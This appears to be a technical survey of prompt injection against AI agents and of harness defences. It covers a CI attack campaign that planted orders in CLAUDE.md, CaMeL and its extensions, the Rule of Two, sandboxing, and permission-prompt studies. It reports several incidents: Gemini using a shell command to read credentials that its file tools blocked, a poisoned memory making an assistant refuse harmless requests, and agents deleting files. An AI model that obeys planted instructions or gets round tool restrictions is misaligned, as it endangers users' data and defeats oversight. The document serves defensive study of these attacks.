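| Akri | Altered a script that any user could start with a comment | Code ran |
| Microsoft's AI Discovery Agent | Hid a command in a branch name | Code probably ran, judging by a long delay |
| Datadog's code scanner | Hid a command in a file name | Code probably ran, judging by a long delay |
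| Trivy | Altered a set-up step | Code ran, and the attacker took over the repository |
| RustPython | Hid a command in a branch name | The shell started the command, which then failed |
| Ambient Code | Planted instructions for an AI reviewer | The reviewer refused |

Sharma's article gives the number of successes as four, five and six in different places. The evidence supports three certain successes and two likely ones, with RustPython between certain and likely. Six of the seven attacks exploited ordinary mistakes in workflow files, such as running a stranger's code on a machine that holds the project's credentials, so they would have worked on projects that use no AI.

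Only the attack on Ambient Code targeted an agent. The attacker replaced the text of CLAUDE.md, which Claude Code loads as project instructions, with orders for the reviewer to alter the README, commit the change and post an approval. The workflow loaded the attacker's version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recognised the attack, refused and warned the maintainers. It did the same when the attacker rewrote the orders to look like ordinary review guidelines.

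Sharma concludes that Claude's detection was the only defence that held in the whole campaign. But the workflow also limited Claude to a few GitHub commands, none of which could change files, so the harness would have blocked two of the three planted requests even if Claude had followed them. Claude could still post comments, so only its refusal prevented a false approval, which a hurried maintainer might have believed.

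The worst damage was to Trivy, a widely used program that looks for security flaws. The attacker used the stolen credential to make the repository private, delete years of releases and publish a malicious version of Trivy's extension for code editors. Robert explains in *Trivy GitHub repository wiped by AI bot* that the extension contained instructions for AI agents already installed on the victims' computers. In one version, the agents were to write a report on what they found and upload it to GitHub. The extension was available for about 34 hours. No public repository with the expected name exists, so there is no sign that an agent obeyed, but an upload to a private repository would not be visible.

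It is still unclear who was behind the account. Upwind's *hackerbot-claw Operation Review* suggests it may have been a security tester, but that is hard to reconcile with the deleted releases and the malicious extension. According to Boost Security's *MegaGame10418*, another account opened a suspicious pull request at Trivy about five hours before the main attack, and a Trivy maintainer believes from the audit logs that the same attacker used both accounts. The claim that an AI ran the campaign without human help comes mainly from the account's own description.

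Known cases probably understate how often attackers target agents. Guan found that stolen credentials could appear in a job's log without leaving a trace in the public discussion, and maintainers seldom read those logs. Official lists also miss attacks. Two weeks after Madhavapeddy saw the first attempts to exploit the Cohttp flaw, vuln.today found no public attack code for it and no entry in the American government's list of exploited flaws. Ambient Code had configured its workflow to hide Claude's full output, and Sharma could follow the model's reasoning only because GitHub's job summary had kept a copy.

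## Designs that keep untrusted text from choosing actions

The instructions planted at Ambient Code failed mainly because Claude recognised them. Some researchers would rather not depend on the model to recognise attacks. They assume that untrusted text will sometimes deceive it, and they build the harness so that the deception has little effect. The goal is that an attacker who knows the whole design and writes all the untrusted text still can't choose which actions the agent takes.

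Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. They think a general-purpose agent built on current language models is unlikely to meet this standard, because better training and detectors only lower an attacker's chances. They therefore describe six design patterns that limit what an agent can do.

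### Control flow and data flow

An agent's control flow is which tools run, in what order and under what conditions. Its data flow is the values those tools receive.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The control flow is to read the calendar and then send one email. The data flow puts the calendar entries in the body of the email and the boss's address in the recipient field. A stranger who can send the user a calendar invitation might change the control flow by getting the assistant to send a second email with the user's private files, or change only the data flow by making the first email report a meeting that doesn't exist.

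In principle, developers can fully protect an agent's control flow by fixing it before the agent reads anything a stranger wrote. Data flow is harder to protect because the user may want the agent to use a stranger's text, for example when asking it to email the contents of a calendar that includes other people's invitations.

### Patterns from a fixed menu to a quarantined reader

The most restrictive pattern lets the model choose only from a fixed list of actions. A shop's chatbot might only be able to show a link to the customer's last order, open the password settings or open the payment settings. The model picks an action based on the customer's request and never sees the results, so text in them can't affect it. This is very safe, but it can't work for the labelling agent, which has to read the issue.

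A less restrictive design has the agent write its plan before it reads any untrusted text. For the schedule request, the plan is the two steps above, and a hostile calendar entry can't add a third. The protection this gives depends on what each step can do. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a plan, fixed in advance, that uses two ordinary commands, one to find files and one to move them. An attacker who controls the arguments could use those commands to find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

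*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposes a design with two models. A privileged model plans and can call tools but never sees untrusted text, which is read by a quarantined model that has no tools. When the quarantined model extracts something, such as an address from an email, ordinary software stores it under a name like `$VAR`. The privileged model can then address an email to `$VAR` without seeing the address, which the software fills in when it makes the call.

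A simpler arrangement of this kind works for sorting documents. An agent collecting invoices can give each file to a separate quarantined model that may answer only yes or no. A hostile file can make its model answer yes, but it can't affect how the agent treats any other file.

These patterns assume that the user's request can be trusted. However, users sometimes paste website text into a request without noticing what it contains. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore also suggest deleting the request from the model's input once the agent has turned it into, for example, a database query. The pasted text then can't influence how the model presents the results.

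### How CaMeL works

Researchers at Google DeepMind found a gap in the dual-LLM pattern, according to Willison (2025) in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. For example, a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model looks up the address, but if an attacker has edited the notes, it may return the attacker's address. The agent then sends the document to the attacker while following its plan exactly.

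Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues addressed this problem with CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL keeps the two models and adds an interpreter and a set of policies, both ordinary software.

The privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. The program contains every tool call the agent may make. The interpreter runs the program. When the program needs a value from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable. The privileged model doesn't receive the answer.

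The interpreter also tracks each value's provenance, or where it came from. It attaches two tags to each value, one listing its sources and one listing who may read it (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026, *CaMeLoT*). A value computed from other values inherits their tags, so an address extracted from the meeting notes is as untrusted as the notes.

Before each tool call, a policy checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then allows or denies the call. Nikolaou and colleagues describe a policy that lets a banking agent change the user's password only if the new password comes from a trusted source. A policy for email could allow messages only to recipients the user named. In Bob's case, that policy would stop the email, or the agent could ask the user to approve the address.

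Hardy's capabilities tied the name of a file to the permission to use it. CaMeL's tags serve a similar purpose by letting the software distinguish what the user asked for from what a stranger supplied, even when both are in the same tool call.

### Issue 412 under CaMeL

Suppose a CaMeL version of the labelling agent is given issue 412, which reports the crash on the settings page and includes a hidden paragraph with instructions to read the runner's secrets and post them in a comment.

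The job gives the privileged model the maintainer's request, which is to label issue 412 with one of seven labels. The model hasn't seen the issue, and writes a program like this:

```
issue = read_issue(412)
label = ask_quarantined_model("Which label fits?", issue, allowed=LABELS)
add_label(412, label)
```

The interpreter runs the first line and tags the issue's text as coming from an outsider. On the second line, the quarantined model reads the text, including the hidden paragraph. Even if the paragraph deceives the model completely, the model has no tools for reading secrets or posting comments. It can only return text, and the interpreter rejects anything except the seven labels. The model could still return the wrong label, such as "question" instead of "bug".

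The variable `label` inherits the outsider's tag, and the interpreter checks the policy for adding labels. A policy that refused all untrusted values would block every label, because every label depends on what the outsider wrote. A workable policy requires the issue number to come from GitHub's own record of the event and the label to be on the maintainer's list. Both conditions hold, so the agent applies the wrong label and stops.

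Even if the stranger has read the program, the policy and the list of labels in the public repository, they can only choose one of seven labels for their own issue or cause an error. Since the program is the same for every issue, the maintainer could write it once by hand instead of using the privileged model. CaMeL needs that model when each request is different.

Untrusted text can still decide which part of a program runs. The maintainer wants the agent to skip issues that someone is already working on. If the program checks GitHub's assignee field, only people with permission to assign issues can affect the result. If it uses the quarantined model to check whether the comments say someone is working on the issue, any commenter can get it skipped by claiming to be working on it.

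### Results on AgentDojo

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) cites CaMeL's published results for GPT-4o on *AgentDojo*. CaMeL completed 53.6% of the tasks with no attack present, and no attack on it succeeded. In the paper's own run without any defence, GPT-4o completed 83.0% of the tasks, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. CaMeL also needs more computation, with a published median of 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens.

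Other groups have since run CaMeL. Nikolaou and colleagues tested it with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 tasks, without any attacks, and it completed 49. They also ran their own extension of CaMeL on the same tasks. Both systems failed on 22 tasks because the planning model's program didn't do what the user wanted, which a better model might fix. Both blocked another 17 because the program broke a security rule. A better model won't necessarily help with those, since some legitimate tasks require the agent to act on a stranger's text.

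*SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59. CaMeL's published code had to be adapted to the benchmark, which may explain some of the difference from CaMeL's published result.

The 0% attack success rate is not strong evidence for CaMeL, because a simple filter matched it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a model to rewrite each tool result and remove suspicious instructions. This also reduced the attack success rate to 0%, and the agent completed 74.1% of the tasks. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks are weak. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they studied by adapting their attacks, so a filter's perfect score on fixed attacks is little evidence that it would stop adaptive ones. The better argument for CaMeL is that its quarantined model cannot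 add a tool call, even when it is deceived.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) also checks this argument formally, using a small agent that reads private notes and a public email and then sends a reply. Without tags, the quarantined model can quote the notes in the reply, and the program sends them. CaMeL-style tags mark the reply as private, so the interpreter refuses to send it. A computer-checked proof shows that this holds for every possible behaviour of the quarantined model. The proof applies to this example rather than to the whole of CaMeL, but no benchmark can cover every possible behaviour.

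### What the guarantee leaves out

With CaMeL, an agent can still take the right action with a false value from untrusted text. An attacker can still use a calendar entry to put a false meeting into the email to the boss, and an applicant can still claim experience they don't have on a resume. If the value can be any text, as in an email, the attacker may do real damage, for instance by asking a colleague to approve a payment.

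Somebody has to write policies that catch the dangerous cases. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives an example in which the agent extracts a recipient's address from an untrusted email. An injected instruction can't change the subject or the body, because the program fixes both, and the address is correctly tagged as untrusted. But the tag has no effect by itself, so if nobody has written a policy about recipients, the email goes to whatever address the attacker chose.

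CaMeL's policies also check one tool call at a time, so they can't naturally require, for example, that an agent which opens an incident ticket eventually closes it. CaMeLoT extends CaMeL to check such rules before the program runs, by following every path the program could take. In a simulated security team, it caught all seven unsafe programs, while a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. Nikolaou and colleagues deliberately chose rules that CaMeL can't express, so this result shows what the extension adds but not how often agents need it.

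When a policy doesn't settle whether an action is allowed, the agent can ask the user. Willison worries that people who see many such questions will start saying yes to everything, much as OpenAI worried about repeated trust prompts. An attacker who knows the policies could try to make a hostile address look like one the user would approve. Whether the attack works then depends on the user's answer, which CaMeL's guarantee doesn't cover.

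CaMeL also has to trust its tool descriptions, because the privileged model reads them. A malicious MCP server could put instructions in a description and influence the program the model writes. The design protects against hostile tool results but not against this attack. An installation that lets strangers write any other part of the privileged model's input has the same problem.

Finally, information can escape without appearing in a successful tool call. In the example with the private notes, an attacker who could see the arguments of refused requests would learn about the notes. Showing only which tool the interpreter refused would be harmless. A program can also reveal a secret by acting differently depending on the secret's value, much as Claude Code leaked one through its choice of pages to fetch. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to prevent this by tagging everything that depends on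 such a choice.

### When the attacker can predict the plan

Some agents operate a computer by looking at screenshots and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents. It assumes an attacker who knows the task and the tools and can roughly predict the program.

The privileged model can't see the screen, so its programs have to cover whatever might be there. They contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches on average, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL on *AgentDojo*. A separate model looks at each screenshot and answers questions such as whether the login page is open, and the answers determine which branch runs. On OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, this design kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models without it.

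An attacker still couldn't add an action, but could influence which of the prepared actions the agent took. Foerster and colleagues call this "branch steering". Almost every browsing task may require closing a cookie notice, so they had put standard steps for it in the privileged model's system prompt. To test the attack, they placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The program included a step to find and click the cookie notice, the vision model found the fake one, and the click opened the attacker's site.

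Knowledge of the design does help the attacker here, because someone who knows that the agent always looks for cookie notices knows to imitate one. A policy can't easily prevent such an attack either. It can check the recipient of an email, but a click at a given point on the screen may close a notice or open a malicious site, depending on what is there.

Foerster and colleagues tried comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm the result. They also designed attacks on both checks. An attacker who controls part of the page can change its code as well as its appearance, and small changes to an image's pixels can make the vision model give a plausible wrong answer. These checks may stop many attacks, but they make the system depend on a model's judgement again, which CaMeL was meant to prevent.

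### Passing work between agents

Issue 412 may cause more trouble if the labelling agent labels it "bug", because a nightly job then hands it to a coding agent with write access. Suppose the labelling agent also summarises the issue, and the coding agent receives the summary as its request. CaMeL treats a request as trusted, so the stranger's text, which the first agent kept away from its own privileged model, reaches the second agent's privileged model.

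*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this with three CaMeL agents running GPT-5.2. One coordinated the work, one read a database, and one sent messages. The user wanted a summary of job applicants sent to a colleague on Slack. The researchers planted in the database an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating and database agents' programs were the same with and without the attack. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose program then included the email to the outside address.

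They also proved that in any such group, if one agent can read untrusted data and the agents can pass results to each other as requests, a stranger's text will determine another agent's actions on at least one task. Protecting each agent separately therefore doesn't protect the group.

Their solution, multi-CaMeL, splits every request that one agent sends another into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects the instructions if any part of them depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's privileged model can refer to the data by name but can't read it. In the labelling example, the coding agent's instructions would be to fix the problem described in a variable that contains the summary.

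Peters-Gill and colleagues tested this on a version of *AgentDojo* with several agents, using 949 attacks per model.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Every successful attack on separately protected agents came through another agent's request. The benchmark shows little or no benefit for the two newest models, because its attacks rarely worked on them anyway. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's result may reflect weak attacks rather than a secure model. They also ran all the CaMeL versions without policies, so the experiment tested only whether strangers could change the agents' actions, not whether they could change the values.

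On a separate benchmark of industrial tasks, using CaMeL in each agent lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. With Multi-CaMeL, the drop for those two models was less than one point larger. Their smaller drops suggest that CaMeL will reduce task completion less as models get better at planning, at least for tasks that an agent can plan in advance.

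### Tasks that can't be planned in advance

The coding agent can't plan much before it reads the issue, because the issue describes what is broken. The same goes for setting up a project from its README.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' safest design for a coding agent lets it see outside code and documentation only as a strictly formatted list of functions, with names limited to, for example, 30 characters. An instruction would be unlikely to get through in this format, but the agent loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

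AgentDyn, a 2026 benchmark by Li and colleagues, contains 60 tasks in shopping, daily life and GitHub work, many of which require the agent to follow harmless instructions it finds along the way. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) and *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) both report that CaMeL completed none of the tasks. Each paper proposes a design that lets the agent adapt to what it reads but loses part of CaMeL's guarantee.

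Agent-Sentry learns what an agent normally does from records of earlier legitimate runs, so nobody has to write policies by hand. Each record shows which tools the agent called and where every argument came from. When the agent proposes an action, a classifier compares it with these records and allows it, blocks it or marks it as unclear. An unclear action goes ahead if its sensitive arguments are already known and come from trusted sources. Otherwise, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's request.

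Sequeira and colleagues assume that the attacker can write to outside sources such as emails, and that this text may mislead the agent's model. They also assume that the user, the tools' code and the system prompt can be trusted. They don't try to stop attacks that only change what the agent tells the user, such as a false summary or a link to a fraudulent site. On *AgentDojo* and AgentDyn together, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs.

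Those injections came with the benchmarks, so the figures don't show how Agent-Sentry would do against an attacker who knew how it worked. Such an attacker could try to make the agent's model give a false source for an argument, since Agent-Sentry gets this information from the model itself. Sequeira and colleagues acknowledge that these source labels aren't fully reliable on their own. The attacker could also try to manipulate the judging model, whose input may include an excerpt of the attacker's text. Willison would object even to the published rate, since he argues that "in application security 99% is a failing grade". About one in eighteen of the otherwise successful injections got past Agent-Sentry, and an attacker can make many attempts.

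ATrust starts with only the user's request as trusted information and adds to it during the task. Whenever a tool returns text, a small model trained for the purpose splits the text into pieces and marks each as related or unrelated to the task. The related pieces join the trusted information and help determine the next action, and the agent ignores the rest. For example, an agent booking a restaurant can use a verification code that arrives by email and ignore an unrelated instruction in the same inbox.

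Zhang and Lu assume a black-box attacker who can plant text on outside services but can't control the user, the provider or the tools. With GPT-4o, ATrust lowered the attack success rate on AgentDyn from 37.8% to 4.4%, and they report that the agent completed 10% more tasks. These results are also for the benchmark's own 560 attacks, and Zhang and Lu don't say that the attacker knows about the defence.

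That omission matters more for ATrust than it would for CaMeL. Zhang and Lu expect injected instructions to be unrelated to the task, because such instructions usually pursue a different goal. But the attacks that worked on GPT-5 in Hofer and colleagues' tests looked like part of the task, and Tenet's fake error report offered a fix for the error the developer wanted fixed. An attacker who knew that ATrust accepts whatever seems related would write that kind of text, and ATrust might then add it to the information the agent trusts.

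## Designs that limit what a deceived agent can do

ATrust and Agent-Sentry still need a model to tell good text from bad, and CaMeL struggles with tasks that the agent can't plan in advance. For such tasks, a developer can assume that the model will sometimes follow a stranger's instructions, and limit what the agent can reach when it does.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can follow a stranger's instructions to collect private data and send it to them. Willison doesn't trust filters to catch every attack, so he advises users never to combine the three. This is hard for people who connect their own tools through MCP, because a single server can provide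 all three. GitHub's MCP server, for example, could read issues written by strangers, read private repositories, and create pull requests that exposed what it had read.

The trifecta covers only theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) also covers damage, and defines its three properties more broadly:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can have access to sensitive systems or private data.
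- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

Until prompt injection can be reliably detected and refused, an agent should have at most two of these three properties in a session. An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision, either by a person or through another reliable check. "Change state" includes deleting a file or paying a bill, and "sensitive systems" includes a production server that contains no secrets.

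Meta's example is an email assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the user's inbox. One design lets the assistant read only mail from trusted senders, so the message never reaches it. Another runs it in a test environment with no real mail to steal. A third lets it send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft.

A session here means one context window, the text in the model's input. Meta also allows an agent to swap properties during a session if it can't switch back. For example, an agent could browse the web, then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems.

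Starting a new session helps less if the agent keeps files or memories from the old one. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Taming OpenClaw*, planted a false rule in the memory of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. The assistant then kept refusing harmless requests in later sessions. If a session handles untrusted input, the next session should therefore treat anything it leaves behind as untrusted too.

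### The labelling agent with one property removed

Suppose the labelling agent has all three properties. It reads issue 412, its runner holds an API key and a token that can read private repositories, and it can post labels and comments.

| Property removed | How | What the project loses |
|---|---|---|
| A | Sort only issues written by project members | Most of the work, since outsiders write most of the issues worth sorting |
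| B | Let the agent read only the public repository, and keep every secret off its machine | Comparison with private bug reports or customer records |
| C | Let the agent suggest a label that a maintainer applies | Automatic labelling |

A public project gives up the least by removing B. The agent then works only from text that anyone can read, so it has no secrets to steal. Calling the model still requires an API key, but a separate program can hold the key and forward the agent's requests.

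Changes elsewhere in the project can give B back to the agent without anyone noticing. Once the project adds the nightly job that hands issues labelled "bug" to a coding agent, the labelling agent affects a sensitive system, even though its own permissions haven't changed.

A fixed list of labels restricts C but doesn't remove it. With seven labels and the option of applying none, the agent has eight possible responses to an issue, and its choice can carry

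log₂ 8 = 3 bits

of information. If a deceived agent could read a secret of 240 bits, an attacker could recover it by opening 240 / 3 = 80 issues and looking at their labels. The repository token would be safe, because GitHub creates a new one for each job, but an API key that stays the same for months would not. The fixed list prevents vandalism well, but it protects a secret only if the agent can't read that secret in the first place.

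### Harm with only two properties

Meta's original diagram marked every pair of properties as "safe". Willison objected in *Prompt injection* that an agent with A and C can do harm without any private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes every system that matters to the user's security, so an agent without B can only make changes somewhere harmless, such as a tight sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

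With this reply, the rule still holds but is harder to apply. A maintainer who thinks B covers only secrets would let the labelling agent close public issues without supervision, and a stranger could then try to get it to close every open bug report. If the maintainer also counted the issue tracker under B, they would conclude that the same agent has all three properties and needs supervision.

An agent with A and B can also mislead its owner, for example by dismissing a real intrusion after reading a poisoned security log. Meta says the rule doesn't cover false information in the agent's answers or the agent's own mistakes.

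A coding agent can do serious damage even if it reads only trusted text, and such mistakes are common. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents damaging, losing or leaking files. A wrong action by the model contributed to 130 of them and prompt injection to only 21. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell uses that character as shorthand for it. The reports probably understate the share of prompt injection, since victims may never notice it.

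### From a written instruction to a missing credential

A developer who decides what to withhold from an agent also needs a way to enforce that decision. The layers of enforcement below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Layer | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | The model's compliance | The model ignores or loses the instruction |
| Pattern check on commands | Code that compares a command's text with a list | Another command has the same effect |
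| Permission rule on a tool | The harness, which runs the tool itself | The agent uses the shell instead |
| Operating-system sandbox | The operating system | The harm happens inside the permitted area, or the user turns the sandbox off |
| Credential the agent never holds | The absence of anything to steal | The program that holds the credential carries out a harmful request |

Written instructions failed in 56 of the reports. In 38 the model ignored them, and in 28 the harness dropped them while shortening a long conversation (some reports involved both). A better model wouldn't solve the second problem, because the instructions are no longer in its input.

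Instructions can appear to work very well in a test. Willison's *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”* describes a challenge in which Fernando Irarrázaval invited people to email his OpenClaw assistant and extract a secret from it. The assistant ran Claude Opus 4.6 with four short rules, one of which forbade it to reveal credentials in response to an email. Nobody succeeded in about 6,000 attempts. The challenge included no comparison without the rules, so the model's training may explain most of this result.

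In 52 reports, checks that match a command's text against patterns were too easy to get around. To prevent deletion, for example, such a check has to block `rm`, `unlink`, an option of `find`, a Python function and many other ways to delete files. More code doesn't solve this problem. Microsoft's Copilot for VS Code has 122 default rules in about 5,600 lines of code, and they still examine the command's text instead of what the command does to files.

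A permission rule on a built-in tool is more dependable because the harness runs the tool and can check the actual path. But the rule doesn't apply to the shell, a gap that appears in 77 reports. Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, describes an example that the security company PromptArmor found in Google's Antigravity. The file tools blocked access to a file containing cloud credentials. Gemini noted in its visible reasoning that a shell command might work, then used one to print the file.

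A sandbox also covers the programs the shell starts. In 41 reports, the sandbox either blocked legitimate work, such as tests and builds, or allowed harm to files the agent needed. Some harnesses offer to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to turn the sandbox off.

These counts don't measure how often each layer fails, because a widely used safeguard will produce more reports than a rarely used one. The order in the table is based on how the layers work.

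Keeping a credential away from an agent prevents theft but not misuse. If another program uses the credential on the agent's behalf, a deceived agent can still ask that program to delete a database, so the program needs its own list of permitted requests. If an agent must hold a credential, Willison recommends one for a test account with a strict spending limit.

### Claude Code and Codex compared

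In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) examined the source code of eleven coding agents in July 2026. For Claude Code they used a circulating copy of the source, so their description of it may be out of date.

Claude Code reviews an action in up to three stages: fixed rules, then a model that classifies the action, then a question to the user. Background helpers can't ask the user, so the harness blocks any action that would have needed a question. A sandbox is available, but users have to turn it on.

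Codex relies more on its sandbox, which works on Linux, macOS and Windows. On Linux, the sandbox makes the file system read-only except for chosen folders and can block programs from using the network. Codex also applies a layer of fixed rules on top of the sandbox, and these rules can include their own test cases. For example, a rule that allows `git status` can include `git push` as a command it must not match, and Codex checks this when it loads the rule.

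The study's April edition described Codex as having only rules and a sandbox. By July, Codex also had a model called Guardian, which reviews actions that would otherwise need the user's approval and rejects them if it runs out of time or returns a malformed answer. Codex had copied most of the names of Claude Code's hooks, too. The two designs now have similar parts and differ mainly in their defaults. According to Zhong and colleagues, Codex lets the agent write anywhere in the project without asking, while Claude Code asks first.

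A sandbox matters most when every reviewer has mistakenly approved a harmful command. In Claude Code without its sandbox, that command runs with all of the user's permissions. In Codex's sandbox, it can ruin the project and may be able to read files elsewhere, but it can't change those files, and it can't send anything out if the network is off. These limits no longer apply if someone approves rerunning the command outside the sandbox.

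Five of the eleven agents have no built-in sandbox, and a sixth, Hermes, has none unless the user runs it in a container or on another machine. Pi's makers deliberately left one out, arguing that a partial sandbox "would be easy to misunderstand as a security boundary". The warning is fair, but the omission leaves users to set up a real boundary themselves.

### Whether people read what they approve

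Meta's rule permits an agent with all three properties if a person approves its actions. The protection then depends on whether that person notices a dangerous request.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of these prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate alone doesn't show carelessness. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes.

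In a controlled study, Anthropic paid a research company to have 1,053 professional testers work on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. Testers rejected about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

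The testers may have been less careful than usual because they were not working on their own projects, or more careful because they knew someone was evaluating them. Even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still approve about 59% of dangerous commands.

Many users have stopped answering permission prompts. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. Almost half of active command-line users have written rules that allow certain shell commands automatically, and most of those rules allow either any command or an interpreter such as Python, which can run anything. In Zhong and colleagues' collection, automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports. In 31 reports, some of them among those 80, the prompt contained too little information for the user. For instance, a user who asked Codex to replace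 one word in a file had to judge a line of shell code containing several commands.

Anthropic's answer is auto mode, in which a classifier, rather than the user, reviews each tool call. The classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands, or 89%. Testers caught six of the 116 it allowed, so keeping the person as a second check would have raised the total only to 89.6%.

The evidence that auto mode stops prompt injection is weaker. Trajectory Labs, an outside company, ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the same models with permission checks turned off, so the classifier had almost nothing to catch. The attacks had also been tuned against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. The test gives stronger evidence for the value of a reviewer in Codex,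 where automatic review lowered the attack success rate against GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

Other tests found gaps in auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* examined 253 actions in tasks where the user's intention was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed well over the 17% that Anthropic had reported for real traffic, partly because it didn't check file edits. In August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code with Opus 5 to run a malicious program, and he claims an 80% success rate. The agent unpacked an archive containing a file named after one of Python's standard components, which ordinary-looking code then loaded. In a few runs Claude noticed and tried to stop the program, but auto mode blocked the clean-up command.

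Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems. This is consistent with the study if such reviews are rare, because the testers did worst after many prompts.

Zhong and colleagues try to make the questions rarer and easier to answer. Their file system, YoloFS, lets the agent run commands freely but holds every change in a separate area until the user accepts it. It asks the user only about sensitive access, such as a program trying to read the user's login key, and it names the file instead of showing a command. It also shows the agent what each command changed. In 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the changes were still waiting for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before with fewer questions. Users could still accept the final list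 of changes without reading it, and nobody has repeated Anthropic's experiment with this kind of review.

### Design rules and their costs

The trust failures in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI suggest six rules for harness developers.

| Rule | Failure it would have prevented | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Keep one definition of "safe" | Claude Code ran a command that one list allowed and another would have restricted | The strictest use sets the standard, so harmless commands need approval |
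| Check at the moment of use | Gemini CLI checked its allowlist only at the start | Every action needs a check, and one check can't detect a harmful sequence |
| Tie approval to exact file contents | Agents ran settings that had changed since the user approved the folder | More prompts |
| Give each stage its own workspace and token | Codex's second pass loaded instructions left by its first | Slower jobs, and developers must pass each result on explicitly |
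| Treat every permitted host as a way out | Claude Code leaked a secret through download counters | The agent loses access to useful sites |
| Protect files that later runs obey | A stranger's issue could change AGENTS.md | The agent can't update its own instructions |

YoloFS checks file access when it happens, so a rule about the user's login key applies equally to `cat`, a Python script or a program hidden in a dependency. It can't detect a secret leaking through a series of individually harmless web requests, because those aren't file operations.

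A harness can tie approval to the contents of the settings file by storing a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does, and asking for approval again when the hash no longer matches. The hash must also cover any script that the settings start, or an attacker can change the script and leave the settings alone. OpenAI's objection to repeated questions is partly supported by Anthropic's study, in which people became less careful as prompts accumulated. Hashing only the files that can start programs or widen permissions would reduce the number of prompts.

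Agents have leaked data through hosts they were allowed to contact. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, could contact only listed domains, including Anthropic's own. PromptArmor planted instructions that gave the agent an attacker's API key and got it to upload files to the attacker's Anthropic account. Antigravity's list included a site for recording incoming requests. Salesforce still trusted a domain after letting it expire, and researchers bought it. Before allowing a host, a developer should therefore ask who could receive or observe data sent through it, both now and if its ownership changes.

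Willison thinks outward communication is usually the easiest part of the trifecta to remove. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT does this by limiting outgoing requests with fixed rules that no model can override. Injected text can still distort an answer, and the mode removes some features. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, says the mode isn't meant for everyone, but that losing those features is worthwhile for people whose identity or data puts them at higher risk. The labelling agent could do almost all its work under such limits, because it needs to reach only GitHub and its model.

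Some harnesses already protect the files that control how an agent behaves in later runs. Codex keeps its `.codex` and `.agents` folders read-only even inside a project the agent is allowed to change. Hightower, who writes about harness engineering, reports that Claude Code now ignores a project's own settings if they would turn on auto mode.

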